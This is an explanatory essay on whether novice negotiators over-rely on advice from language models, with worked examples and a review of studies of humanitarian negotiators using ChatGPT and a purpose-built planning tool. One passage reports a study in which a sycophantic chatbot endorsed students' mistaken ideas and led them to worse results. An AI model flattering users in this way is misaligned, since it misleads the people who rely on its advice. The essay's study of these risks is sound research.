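# Inexperienced negotiators and advice from language models: over-reliance, and whether tools narrow the experience gap

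## Negotiation, AI advice and what counts as over-reliance

In a negotiation, parties who want different things try to agree on terms each can accept. People negotiate over pay, contracts, lawsuits and access for aid convoys, and they have long taken advice from lawyers, agents and older colleagues. Many now also ask a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which is trained on huge amounts of text and can reply fluently to almost any request.

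Suppose an aid worker in her first posting has to get a truck of medicines through an armed group's checkpoint. She describes the situation to a chatbot and asks what she could offer. Most of the reply is sensible, including a reminder to decide beforehand what she will refuse, but one suggestion is to give the commander a list of the patients who will receive the medicines, as a sign of goodwill. The commander could use the list to find his enemies, which a colleague with ten years in the region would notice but a newcomer may miss.

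The case is invented, but access to vulnerable people is the most common subject of humanitarian negotiations, according to Devex's *The rules of humanitarian negotiation*, and aid workers do use these tools. In the Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *Humanitarian AI January 2026 pulse survey research briefing note* (2026), 95.3% of respondents had used AI for work, and 75% used it daily or weekly. Of those who used it, 67.8% used commercial products such as ChatGPT and Copilot. Only 34% of respondents had received AI training from their organisation. The survey covered 1,729 practitioners in more than 120 countries, according to the Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *75% of humanitarians now use AI regularly*, but these figures cover work in general and do not show how many people ask AI about negotiations.

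The aid worker's case raises the questions of whether inexperienced people follow bad AI advice more often than experienced people do, and whether AI tools can bring a beginner's results closer to an expert's. Hopes of narrowing that gap rest mainly on structured tools, which lead the user through fixed steps of preparation, analysis or feedback instead of providing only an open chat window.

### The terms of a bargain

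Shea, Kallala and colleagues (2024), in *ACE*, built an AI negotiation coach around a business-school exercise about a used Honda. The buyer has a cheque for $13,500 and could buy a Ford she likes less for the same sum, so she will pay at most $13,500 for the Honda. This is her walk-away point, the worst terms she will accept. The seller can trade the car in at a dealer for $12,500, so that is his walk-away point. Any price between the two figures suits both of them at least as well as leaving, and this $1,000 range is the zone of possible agreement. If the dealer had offered the seller $14,000, there would be no such zone, and the buyer should take the Ford.

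Neither side knows the other's limit, so neither knows where the zone lies. Guides such as *reservation point*, from the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School, usually advise negotiators to work out their own alternative, limit and target, and then to estimate the other side's.

The target is the best price the buyer can realistically hope for. Shea and colleagues place a sound target in the lowest third of the range between the bottom of the market and the buyer's walk-away point. Similar Hondas sell for $11,000 to $15,000, so the target should lie between $11,000 and about $11,833. The seller in the exercise would never go that low, but the buyer does not know this and, with a higher target, would not test how far the seller will move.

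The first offer tends to pull later figures towards itself. Under the rules in *ACE*, a buyer who makes the first offer should open at no more than 90% of her target, or $10,530 for a target of $11,700. If the seller has already named a price, the midpoint between that price and her offer should be at or below her target. Against an asking price of $14,000, she would have to offer at most $9,400. These are teaching rules, and they leave out a good deal, including the risk that a seller may take $9,400 as an insult.

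Haggling over one price divides a fixed sum, so every dollar one side gains is a dollar the other loses. When Shea and colleagues recorded MBA students playing out the Honda case, the average deal was about $12,900, which gives the buyer $600 of the $1,000 and the seller $400. In a job offer, salary, benefits and start date are all open at once, and the Program on Negotiation's *integrative negotiation* uses this example to explain how trades across several issues create value for both sides. Suppose an early start is worth $4,000 to the employer and costs the candidate $1,000 in lost holiday. If she agrees to start early in return for $2,500 more pay, each side gains $1,500. A negotiator who negotiates only over salary, whether by choice or on an adviser's suggestion, will miss this trade.

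Humanitarian negotiators work with two limits, while the car buyer has one. Ma, Mei and colleagues (2024), who designed an AI tool with such negotiators, define both in *ChatGPT, Don't Tell Me What to Do*. The bottom line is the walk-away point, where a deal's benefits no longer outweigh its risks. A red line marks a concession that breaks a core principle, such as neutrality, or carries unacceptable risk. For example, handing over the patient list crosses a red line even if the truck gets through.

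### What makes a negotiation high-stakes

A buyer who overpays for a Honda loses some money, but mistakes in other negotiations can be irreversible. The aid worker cannot take the list back, and an employee who signs away a legal claim usually cannot revive it. Concessions can also lead to further demands. Ma and colleagues note that in humanitarian talks, each compromise raises the risk of more.

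The other side also changes its beliefs and behavior in response to an offer, so advice that was sound when the aid worker asked for it may be unsound ten minutes later. One negotiator told Ma and colleagues about gunfire during talks, after which leaving security to the local guards no longer seemed wise.

Negotiators also get poor feedback. A buyer who pays $13,200 can be satisfied and never learn that the seller would have taken $12,500. The textbook section *Why Are People Ineffective Negotiators?* attributes the problem to a shortage of timely and accurate feedback rather than a lack of experience. Thompson and DeHarpport (1994) tested this in *Social judgment, feedback, and interpersonal learning in negotiation*, with pairs of people who bargained four times. Those who received a full diagnosis of their opponent's interests after each task later judged opponents more accurately and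 reached agreements with more joint gain. Participants who were told only their opponent's final result did not improve, and real negotiators often do not learn even that.

### Three kinds of experience

Years in the job are a rough guide to skill if practice improves some negotiating skills but not others. In *The influence of experience on negotiation performance*, experience improved people's performance only on tasks that rewarded trading one issue against another. In *A method for examining learning in negotiation*, Thompson (1992) reports that students became better at trading across issues as they gained experience, but worse at noticing issues on which both sides wanted the same thing. An "expert" in a study may therefore have a long career but also some settled bad habits.

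"Experience" can also mean three different things. Negotiating experience is practice at setting limits, making offers and reading an opponent. Subject-matter experience is knowledge of what the talks are about, such as the region, the branch of law or the going rate for a job. AI experience is practice with the models, which teaches users how to word a request and where the answers tend to go wrong.

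People acquire negotiating skill, knowledge of the subject and skill with AI separately. A hostage negotiator who buys a house knows how to bargain but perhaps nothing about damp. A nurse may know which medicines a clinic cannot do without but have never negotiated with an armed man. A programmer who uses language models all day may be about to negotiate her first salary. The Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *How are humanitarians using AI in 2026?* presents survey results in which only 3% of humanitarians call themselves expert users of AI. Ma and colleagues watched seasoned negotiators use ChatGPT, and ten of them pasted in a whole case file, hoping to get the result in one go.

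Different kinds of experience help people catch different errors. Someone who knows the region can see what is wrong with the patient list, someone practised at bargaining can recognise a weak opening offer, and someone familiar with language models will suspect a court case that the model has made up. A finding about "novices" therefore means little unless we know what they were new to. Many experiments cannot show how novices differ from experts because they included no experts. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of how people use AI advice, and 20 of them had recruited lay users or crowd workers.

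### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means following wrong AI advice when one's own judgement, or a feasible check, would have done better. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring AI advice that is better than one's own judgement. Both terms describe behaviour. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reliance from trust, since a person may rely on a system merely to save time. The aid worker over-relies if she hands over the list when one call to a colleague would have stopped her. She under-relies if she ignores the reminder about limits and then gives way on the spot.

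Researchers define over-reliance differently. Most of the experiments ask for a first answer, show the advice and then ask for a final answer. Ten of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed count any acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance. Another ten count only cases where the person first had the right answer and then gave it up, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) does the same. The choice of definition matters a great deal when comparing novices with experts, because novices start out wrong more often and so have fewer right answers to abandon. Only the broader definition counts a novice who starts with a wrong answer and then accepts wrong advice. If the first answer and the advice agree, the answers don't show whether the person relied on the advice.

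Over-reliance is harder to identify in negotiation because there is often no right answer to compare with. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest judging such cases by outcome. By their test, a person over-relies if she uses the model and misses her goal, and under-relies if she doesn't use it and fails when it would have brought success. The test is unreliable for a single negotiation because luck also affects the outcome. A buyer who uses the model to make a well-judged offer would count as over-relying if someone else had already bought the car. The test works better across many people in the same negotiation, where the effects of luck average out.

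### Weight of advice

When the answers are numbers, researchers can measure how far a person moves towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it completely. Suppose the Honda buyer plans to open at $11,000, gets advice to open at $12,500, and opens at $12,200. She has moved $1,200 of a possible $1,500, so the weight is 0.8.

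Even a weight as high as 0.8 shows over-reliance only if the advice was bad. Suppose the seller asks $14,000 and the two sides meet halfway. If the buyer had opened at $11,000, they would have settled at $12,500. After taking the advice, she opens at $12,200 and they settle at $13,100, so the advice has cost her $600. But if the seller has a rival bid of $12,100 and won't talk to anyone who starts lower, the advice saved the deal, even though she gave it the same weight.

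A high weight on advice can be reasonable for a person who knows little. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) models the weight as r / (1 + r), where r is how precise a person thinks the advice is relative to her own estimate. A weight of 0.8 corresponds to an r of 4, so the buyer acts as though the AI's figure were four times as precise as hers. That may be about right for someone who has never bought a car, but an experienced dealer who gave the advice the same weight would be ignoring good knowledge. A finding that novices move further toward the advice than experts do is therefore not enough to show that novices over-rely on it.

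People usually rely on advice too little, at least when making plain estimates. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. Moving halfway is a sensible default when two independent estimates are about equally sound, so in much of this people underused the advice. But the participants were estimating things like the distance between two cities, with no opponent involved. They also responded to how good the adviser seemed, so bad advice from an impressive source would get the same 48%.

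The measure can also exaggerate small changes. If the buyer plans to offer $12,400, is advised to offer $12,500 and opens at $12,600, the weight is 2, although she has raised her offer by only $200. Averaging the weights can also hide differences in how people use advice. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024) point out in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* that a person who ignores advice 70% of the time and adopts it fully the other 30% has the same mean weight, 0.3, as one who always moves 30% of the way toward it. In a negotiation the difference could be serious, because a single piece of advice adopted in full may cross a red line.

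### The experience gap

The experience gap is the difference between experts' and novices' results in the same negotiation. It can shrink because novices improve or because experts get worse, for instance by following advice that is poorer than their own judgement. Some invented average prices for the Honda show the possibilities.

| Situation | Novices pay | Experts pay | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
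| No tool | $13,200 | $12,700 | $500 |
| Tool helps novices only | $12,900 | $12,700 | $200 |
| Tool harms experts only | $13,200 | $13,000 | $200 |
| Tool helps both, experts more | $13,100 | $12,550 | $550 |

A headline that a tool "cut the gap by 60%" would fit both the second and third rows. In the last row, everyone gains but the gap grows. Judging whether a tool helps beginners therefore requires all four averages, for novices and experts with and without the tool.

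A smaller gap between novices and experts also doesn't show whether novices over-rely on AI advice. A beginner might accept ten suggestions without checking them, eight of them better than her own ideas and two worse. She may do better than she would have alone, and come closer to the experts, but she has still over-relied twice. The good suggestions can outweigh the bad ones when she is negotiating over a car, but they may not at the checkpoint if one of the bad ones concerns the patient list.

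## Why inexperience could raise reliance, and when a tool narrows the gap

*Advice taking and decision-making* (Bonaccio and Dalal, 2006) reviews psychological research on how people take advice and sets out a model that Bailey and colleagues later used to organise their meta-analysis. In the model, how much people use advice depends on their initial opinion and confidence, what they know about the adviser, whether they can decline the advice, how many advisers there are, the kind of task and the reward for accuracy. If a novice and an expert ask the same chatbot about the same checkpoint, the novice will usually be less sure of her own plan and have less knowledge for judging the chatbot. Either difference could lead her to accept more bad advice.

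### People who know less give advice more weight

In *Receiving Other People's Advice*, Yaniv (2004) asked 30 students to date 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. He then asked each question again, this time with another student's estimate, and paid a bonus for accurate final answers. On average, the half whose first answers were more accurate moved 20% of the way towards the advice, while the less accurate half moved 33%. Yaniv's explanation is that people can recall the reasons behind their own answer but not those behind the adviser's. Someone who knows the period well recalls more reasons, and so stays closer to her first answer.

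People who knew less were right to give advice more weight. In a second experiment, with 48 people, advice cut the errors of the less knowledgeable half by 27%, compared with 6% for the more knowledgeable half. The more knowledgeable gave advice that was far from their first answer about half the weight they gave to nearby advice (0.17 against 0.33), as if they suspected it was wrong. But the less knowledgeable gave distant advice slightly more weight than nearby advice (0.49 against 0.44).

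Yaniv's third experiment comes closest to testing over-reliance, because half of the advice pointed away from the truth. A computer generated the advice by adding a fixed number of years to each participant's first answer or subtracting it. When the advice was far from the first answer, knowledgeable participants gave misleading advice less weight than helpful advice (0.18 against 0.27), but less knowledgeable participants gave it more (0.34 against 0.29). When the advice was closer, the less knowledgeable also gave helpful advice more weight, so they mainly had trouble with the suggestions furthest from their first answers. A newcomer may likewise not know how unusual it is to hand over the patient list.

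These were students answering a history quiz, and "knowledge" meant how accurately they answered, not years of practice. Harvey and Fischer (1997), in *Taking advice*, varied experience by training people in a task to a low, medium or high level before offering them advice. All of them took more advice from advisers with more experience than they had. Even experienced people took some advice from novices, apparently because people are reluctant to refuse help completely. A chatbot that can discuss any region and any branch of law probably looks far more experienced than an aid worker in her first posting, but not more experienced than a colleague who has worked there for ten years. Advice also lets people share responsibility for a decision, as Yaniv notes, and a junior employee may need that more than a senior one.

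### Checking costs a novice more

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) treats over-reliance as a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking advice against the benefit of being right. Participants had to work out which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. When the AI gave only its answer, people accepted more wrong answers in medium-sized mazes than in small ones. When the AI also highlighted its path on the maze, over-reliance fell in the largest mazes, where solving the puzzle alone took the most effort, but not in the others. Written directions ("left, up, right") did no better than no explanation. People also over-relied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

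The same reasoning shows why a novice might check less. Suppose one suggestion in five would cost a car buyer $500. A dealer who glances at each suggestion and catches nine in ten of the bad ones saves $90 per suggestion on average. A first-time buyer may need an hour of searching and still catch only three in ten, which saves her $30. She could reasonably decide $30 isn't worth the hour. If she believes the chatbot is wrong only one time in fifty, the check will seem worth just $3.

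On this account, high stakes should protect novices, because even a poor check is worthwhile when a mistake could kill people. That only works if the novice realises what she could lose and has time to call someone. Solving a maze takes no specialist knowledge, so a harder maze is at best a stand-in for less experience. Vasconcelos and colleagues say they do not know how far their results apply to high-stakes tasks or to open-ended ones without a correct answer, and many negotiations are both high-stakes and open-ended. A chatbot's explanation of its negotiating advice is also more like the written directions than the highlighted path, because the reader has to work out what a paragraph of reasoning would mean at a checkpoint.

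### Confident wording, agreement and missing information

Someone who can't judge the content of advice may judge it by how it sounds. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), language models present their advice with fluent explanations, which make it seem more credible. Fluency is a rough sign of knowledge in a human adviser, because a lawyer who is unsure about a clause will often hesitate. But a model can write as smoothly about a case it has invented as about a real one.

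Experts have other evidence for judging advice, so fluency should sway them less, but signs of quality can still influence them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians who had first answered correctly resisted wrong advice 92% of the time when it had no supporting citation, but only 35% of the time when it had one.

Language models also tend to agree too readily with their users (sycophancy). This could harm novices more than experts because novices have more mistaken ideas for a model to agree with. Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, asked 24 students who were new to machine learning to fix two faulty programs with help from chatbots. One chatbot endorsed the students' mistaken ideas and the other corrected them. The students relied on both to a similar degree, but they followed bad advice from the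 agreeable one more often and got worse results with it. They rated the two as equally helpful, and 71% said they noticed no difference. The experiment had no expert group, so it can't show whether experts would have noticed.

Agreement can mislead experienced people too. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* reports that when a good adviser largely agrees with someone's first opinion, that person's confidence rises significantly but their accuracy hardly changes. An expert with a bad habit, such as negotiating over price alone, could become more confident in it if a chatbot agrees.

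Missing information is harder to catch than a visible mistake. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested something close to this with a simulated AI that highlighted paths through a maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its path had to cross a wall. In one version the highlighting stopped at the wall, and in another it continued in blue on the far side. The 15 people who saw the blue path never accepted a wrong answer. The 16 who saw the path break off sometimes did, and they did not do measurably better than people whose path ran through the wall in the ordinary colour. These groups were very small. The participants also knew that a path should reach an exit, whereas a novice who asks how to negotiate her salary may not know that a good answer would also cover the start date, so she may not notice that the reply is incomplete.

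### Distrustful novices and overconfident experts

Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, summarise earlier research as showing that novices tend to over-rely on advice and experts to under-rely on it, mainly because of how competent they feel. A first-time negotiator who thinks she is naturally good at it may therefore reject advice as readily as a veteran would, without the veteran's ability to tell good advice from bad.

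People who lack confidence may still reject advice if they distrust its source. In *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, people discounted advice because they were confident in their first decision and had little trust in the advice. A novice who has read about chatbots inventing court cases may distrust everything chatbots produce, including a sensible reminder to set a walk-away point.

The link between inexperience and reliance on advice from machines is less clear. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, then gave them all the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off the true weight. People moved 45% of the way towards it when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they thought it came from other people. But the preference for algorithms was weaker among participants who were less comfortable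 with numbers. In another experiment, people who said they were familiar with algorithms relied less on advice, whatever its source.

That other experiment compared 70 national security professionals with 301 members of the public. Both groups guessed the weight in the photograph and made three forecasts, about Tesla's car deliveries, sanctions over a cyberattack and the start of Britain's exit from the European Union. They then received the same advice. The professionals gave it little weight, whether they thought it came from people or an algorithm. When the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than those of the public, who had listened to it. Logg and colleagues also cite an experiment closer to negotiators' work, in which practising attorneys gave less weight to advice about likely verdicts than law students did.

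The two groups differed in more than expertise: 67 of the 70 professionals were men, compared with only about half of the public sample. The advice was also mostly good, so people lost accuracy by ignoring it. On the sanctions question, however, the advice put the chance at 12% and the event happened, so anyone who followed it closely made a poor forecast. An expert who discounts all advice relies too little on good advice but is less misled by bad advice. Which effect is larger depends on how often the adviser is wrong, and these forecasts can't show how often a chatbot would be.

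Better information about an adviser may not stop people from favouring their own judgement. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, participants got feedback after every decision, and in one experiment they also learned how accurate they and their adviser were. They still favoured their own judgement, and missed 13% of the accuracy they could have gained from the advice.

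Experts may also tire of advice. Wolczynski and colleagues had people make a series of personal finance decisions with an AI that advised on either all of them or a random selection. The advice was always sound, but people who considered themselves knowledgeable accepted less of it as the series went on. This decline was smaller when the AI advised on only some decisions. People who thought they knew little, however, tended to accept less of the advice they received when it was selective. A tool that gives advice only when it is likely to be right could therefore help experts more than novices and widen the gap between them.

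### How a tool can narrow the average gap and widen it in bad cases

Because these mechanisms work against each other, a tool's effect depends on how often its advice is bad and how well each user can recognize bad advice. In an invented example, a novice working alone scores 50 points in a negotiation and an expert scores 70. An AI then advises both, and its advice is sound 80% of the time. Anyone who follows sound advice scores 75, anyone who follows unsound advice scores 20, and anyone who rejects the advice gets their unaided score.

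The novice accepts 95% of the sound advice and rejects only 10% of the unsound. The expert accepts 80% of the sound advice and rejects 70% of the unsound. The novice's average scores are then:

sound advice: 0.95 × 75 + 0.05 × 50 = 73.75

unsound advice: 0.90 × 20 + 0.10 × 50 = 23

overall: 0.8 × 73.75 + 0.2 × 23 = 63.6

The table gives the same results for the expert. In the last two rows, a checklist raises the novice's rejection of unsound advice from 10% to 50% and changes nothing else.

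| Situation | Novice | Expert | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 50 | 70 | 20 |
| Tool, when advice is sound | 73.75 | 74 | 0.25 |
| Tool, when advice is unsound | 23 | 55 | 32 |
| Tool, average | 63.6 | 70.2 | 6.6 |
| Tool and checklist, when advice is unsound | 35 | 55 | 20 |
| Tool and checklist, average | 66 | 70.2 | 4.2 |

The tool cuts the average gap from 20 points to 6.6, almost entirely by helping the novice. But in the fifth of cases where the advice is unsound, the gap grows to 32, which a trial that reports only averages would not show. The checklist brings the gap in those cases back to 20, although both people still do worse in them than they would have alone.

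The novice over-relies three times as often as the expert, accepting 90% of unsound advice against the expert's 30%. Accepting nearly everything is still reasonable for the novice, who is so poor at choosing which suggestions to reject that accepting all of them would raise her average slightly, from 63.6 to 64. An expert who accepted everything would drop from 70 to 64. The expert loses more than the novice by following unsound advice (50 points against 30), because the expert gives up a better plan, but loses less by rejecting sound advice (5 points against 25). Experts who ignore good advice may therefore lose little, as long as their own judgement is nearly as good.

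The results depend on the quality of the advice. With the same acceptance rates, the tool would make the expert worse off if less than about 79% of the advice were sound, and the novice worse off if less than about 53% were. The average gap stays below 20 points as long as more than about 38% of the advice is sound. Between about 38% and 53%, the tool therefore narrows the gap while making both negotiators worse off.

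A checklist can also do harm if it makes the novice suspicious of everything. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which forcing people to think before they used an AI's explanation, for example by making them wait for it, reduced their reliance on both wrong and correct predictions. In the invented example, the checklist's benefit disappears if the novice's acceptance of sound advice falls from 95% to 83%. A useful checklist has to help her tell good advice from bad, for instance with a question about who could be hurt if the other side misused what she offers.

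All of this assumes that bad advice lowers the score only moderately. At the checkpoint it could be disastrous. If following unsound advice scores −100 instead of 20, the novice's average without the checklist falls to 42 and the expert's to 63, and both would do better without the tool. With the checklist, the novice averages 54, again better than her unaided 50. The rarer and worse the errors are, the less a good average result helps in deciding whether a beginner should use the tool.

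### When both sides have the tool

A tool that helps one negotiator may stop helping her once her opponent has it too. In the Honda case, the buyer's and seller's limits are $1,000 apart. Suppose the two sides split that $1,000 evenly when their scores are equal, and each point of difference moves $5 to the side with the higher score. Two unaided novices get $500 each. If only the buyer has the tool, she scores 63.6 against the seller's 50, so she gets $568 and he gets $432. If both have it, each gets $500 again. A trial that gave the tool only to buyers would find a $68 gain that would disappear if sellers used it too.

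A novice who faces an expert can still gain when both have the tool, because it helps her more. Without it, she gets $400 and the expert gets $600. With it, she gets $467 on average and the expert gets $533. The total is fixed at $1,000, so the expert loses $67 even though his own score rises slightly. If both receive unsound advice, the novice's average share falls to $340, below the $400 she gets when neither has the tool.

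Tools on both sides could also make the talks fail. Under the teaching rules for the Honda case, the buyer opens at around $10,500, and a seller with a similar coach might open just as far above the likely price. If each takes the other's opening offer as an insult and leaves, they lose the whole $1,000 that two unaided people might have split.

Joint gains don't cancel out in this way. In the job offer where the candidate could start early, the trade is worth $3,000 to the two sides together, but at least one side has to notice it. Suppose each negotiator has a 30% chance of noticing it without a tool and a 70% chance with one. The chance that they find the trade is then 51% with no tools, 79% if one side has a tool and 91% if both do. On average, the first tool adds $840 to what they share and the second adds another $360.

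That calculation assumes the two sides' chances are independent. If both ask the same model, its advice to both may omit the start date, and the second tool would then add little. Advice to conceal as much as possible would also make a trade harder, because each side has to reveal something about its priorities first.

Once they have found the trade, they still have to divide the $3,000 gain, and the novice can lose out again. An experienced employer could offer $1,100 for an early start that costs the candidate $1,000. She would gain $100 and the employer $2,900, so both would be better off, but the gap between their results would grow.

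## What humanitarian negotiators say about novices and ChatGPT

In interviews, humanitarian negotiators have said they fear that novices will accept bad advice from AI, but also hope that a structured tool will help novices catch up. Most of these comments come from two papers by overlapping teams at Harvard. For *Using Large Language Models for Humanitarian Frontline Negotiation* (2024), Ma, Su and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 fill in standard planning templates, and interviewed 13 negotiators. For *ChatGPT, Don't Tell Me What to Do*, Ma and colleagues interviewed 14 negotiators, then watched 18 others plan one case with ChatGPT and another with a tool the team had built.

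Many of the same quotations appear in both papers under the same participant numbers, so the papers aren't independent evidence, and the testimony comes from about 32 people, not 45. Farías and Marchuk, in *Advancing practice through Peer Learning*, describe a professional community of more than 8,500 humanitarian negotiators.

### GPT-4 and the planning templates

Humanitarian negotiators often prepare by sorting what they know into templates. The templates in the Harvard studies come from a field manual published by the Centre of Competence on Humanitarian Negotiation (CCHN, 2019). Médecins sans Frontières, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), two UN agencies and a mediation organisation set up the centre in 2016, according to ICRC's *CCHN Field Manual on Frontline Humanitarian Negotiation*.

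One template, the Island of Agreement, has four lists: facts both sides accept, facts they dispute, norms they share and norms they disagree on. In a training case, the aid organisation Food Without Borders wants to reach displaced people stranded at a border. The organisation and the district governor agree that these people lack food and shelter, but dispute how many there are and whether armed men are among them. Both think nobody should starve, but they disagree about whether aid organisations have a right of access. The talks can start from the points they agree on.

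Another template, the Iceberg, separates what each side demands from its reasoning and its underlying motives. In a second case, tribal leaders have detained the staff of Health for All, which wants to get its people out and scale down its hospital. The leaders demand that the hospital stay fully open, partly to keep the guards in work and get compensation for the families of guards who were hurt or killed. Both sides' underlying motives include concern for the community's health, so handing the hospital over to another organisation might suit them both, although their opening demands conflict.

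Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 the two cases, both anonymised versions of real ones, and ran each prompt 30 times. The model filled in a template in seconds, while negotiators take from hours to a week or more. For the Health for All case, the team compared GPT-4's answers with practitioners' own templates. The average similarity was 0.93 for the Island of Agreement and 0.92 for the Iceberg, and the team concluded that the model's templates were about as accurate as those of human negotiators.

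The similarity score cannot support that conclusion. To calculate it, the team used BERT, an older language model that turns a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar words and subjects tend to get similar lists. If the two lists are treated as arrows a and b, the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The score is 1 if the arrows point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. It measures how much two texts resemble each other overall, not whether either is true. If the practitioner's template contained a mistake, the model would score higher by repeating it than by correcting it.

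A high score also doesn't rule out a dangerous omission. Suppose a practitioner's template makes seven equally important points that have nothing in common, so their arrows are all at right angles. If the model leaves out one point, the similarity would still be √(6/7), or about 0.93. A template could therefore match the reported average and still lack the warning that the commander hunts for his enemies among the patients. Points in a real case share a subject and many words, so leaving one out would usually lower the score even less. One wrong word could also reverse a sentence about whether the guards will be armed, with little effect on the score.

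The similarity score of 0.93 is hard to interpret because Ma and colleagues don't report how a template with a planted error, or one about a different conflict, would score. Embeddings of this kind often give high scores even to unrelated texts. The reported scores do suggest a consistent difference between the model and the practitioners. The least similar pair among GPT-4's 30 Islands of Agreement for this case scored about 0.96, while no comparison with the practitioners' version scored above 0.94. The difference may be only in style, but it could also be in content.

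GPT-4's answers to the same prompt were very similar to each other, scoring about 0.98 on average for these two templates. The team measured this consistency partly to check for hallucination, the invention of false details, but a model can also be consistent by repeating the same false detail 30 times.

The third template, a map of the people and groups with influence over the talks, varied more, with some pairs scoring as low as 0.77. The team instructed GPT-4 to spread the stakeholders out if they all fell in one quarter of the map. In some conflicts, nearly everyone with influence may be on the same side, and a map that spreads them out could lead a newcomer to look for an ally who doesn't exist.

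### How the purpose-built tool works

The interviews showed that negotiators wanted help analysing cases, thinking of compromises and judging risks, but found it hard to word their prompts to ChatGPT. Ma and colleagues therefore built a tool that sends prompts for them to GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. A co-author with more than 30 years of frontline experience helped write the prompts.

The user pastes in a case file and names the two parties. The tool fills in an Island of Agreement and an Iceberg, then uses them to list the issues the parties have to settle. The user can correct any of this before going on. For each issue, the tool then proposes an ideal outcome, a bottom line and a red line for each side.

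In the Food Without Borders case, the ideal outcome is for rations to go only to displaced people, according to their nutritional needs. As its bottom line, the organisation would accept also feeding needy relatives of the local guards. Its red line is feeding the guards themselves or paying labourers with food.

The tool then describes five possible outcomes for each issue, arranged on a scale. The first crosses the user's red line, and the second crosses only the user's bottom line. The third crosses neither side's limits. The fourth crosses the other side's bottom line, and the fifth crosses its red line.

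When the user clicks on an outcome, the tool can produce a table of that outcome's risks. The table covers the safety of field teams, relations with the other side, the other side's leverage, effects on other organisations and on local communities, and the user's reputation. For each, it lists short-term and long-term risks, ways to reduce them and the risk that would remain. The user can edit every entry. If the aid worker at the checkpoint considered handing over her patient list, the entry on communities would at least prompt her to think about who could be hurt.

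The tool can help only with what is in the case file. One participant noticed that the software never suggested anything the document didn't mention, and Ma and colleagues found that neither ChatGPT nor their tool prompted users for missing information. An aid worker who doesn't know why the commander would want the names won't put the reason in the file, and the risk table may then omit it too.

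Red lines raise a similar problem. They normally come from the law and the organisation's mandate and policies, and negotiators aren't allowed to change them. But the tool generates them from the case file, so if the file doesn't mention a rule, the tool may put a red line in the wrong place. Experienced staff would probably know the rule and correct the line, while a new colleague might take the line on the screen as official.

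The definition of the zone of possible agreement changed between versions of the paper. In the October 2024 version, Ma and colleagues include only deals that cross neither side's bottom line. In the June 2025 version, they also include deals beyond one side's bottom line but short of its red line. This version treats the bottom line more as a point where the negotiator can pause and consult superiors than as the point for leaving. A novice who sees a deal inside the zone may think it is safe to sign when a more experienced negotiator would first call headquarters.

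### Why the tool offers options

The tool doesn't recommend one of the five outcomes, partly because the choice depends on how much risk the negotiator is willing to take. A participant in Ma and colleagues' study, who had more than 30 years' experience, said they might take more risk when more lives were at stake, and less if a better solution might still come up. The participant also objected to an AI deciding what to prioritise and what to avoid. In the earlier study, the prompt for the Island of Agreement instructed GPT-4 to recommend both.

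The team's other reason is that someone who receives a recommendation has to work backwards and ask why it might be good or bad. With several options and their risks, the negotiator can start from what they know about the situation and work towards a decision. Ma and colleagues argue that working backwards makes people think less about the problem and can lead them to over-rely on AI.

Negotiators also said they would remain responsible for whatever they did with ChatGPT's advice. They could share some responsibility with a manager or a colleague who took part in the talks, but they couldn't blame a chatbot. People sometimes take advice in order to share responsibility, so this gives them less reason to take ChatGPT's, at least if they have thought about who will answer for a mistake.

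A list of options can still steer the user, because the model writes all five outcomes and the 2025 version describes the middle one as the most balanced. A novice who always picks the middle is in effect following a recommendation. If the model has misjudged one of the limits, the middle will be in the wrong place, and the novice may find this error harder to notice than an explicit bad suggestion.

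### What participants did with ChatGPT

Each session of the second study lasted about an hour. Participants spent 20 minutes planning one case with ChatGPT and 20 minutes planning another with the new tool, then answered questions. For each case they drafted a script that started with points easy for both sides and left the hardest ones until last. The 2024 version reports 15 participants in its introduction but 18 in its methods section. The 2025 version also reports 18 and lists each person's years of experience.

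All 18 participants had used chatbots before. Four had two years' negotiating experience or less and the other 14 had at least seven, so at least six of the ten who pasted in a whole case file had seven years' experience or more. One participant with ten years' experience was more careful, separating the background from the case itself and asking ChatGPT to point out anything confusing in the instructions.

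ChatGPT made serious mistakes on these cases. Ma and colleagues report that it gave low priority to rescuing the kidnapped workers in a hostage negotiation, and failed to consider several points of view in a case about a student protest. The team did not measure how often participants accepted or corrected such errors, so the sessions don't show how often anyone over-relied on ChatGPT.

### How experienced negotiators check the output

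Participants described several ways of checking what ChatGPT produced. One, who works in Japan, imagined ChatGPT advising an organisation to seek public support for a project. That might work in the United States or Europe, but the negotiator's colleagues would reject the advice because the Japanese public doesn't trust nonprofits. Another participant said they would take ChatGPT's analysis as a direction, then ask the people closest to the situation. A third would tell it to use only material approved by the ICRC.

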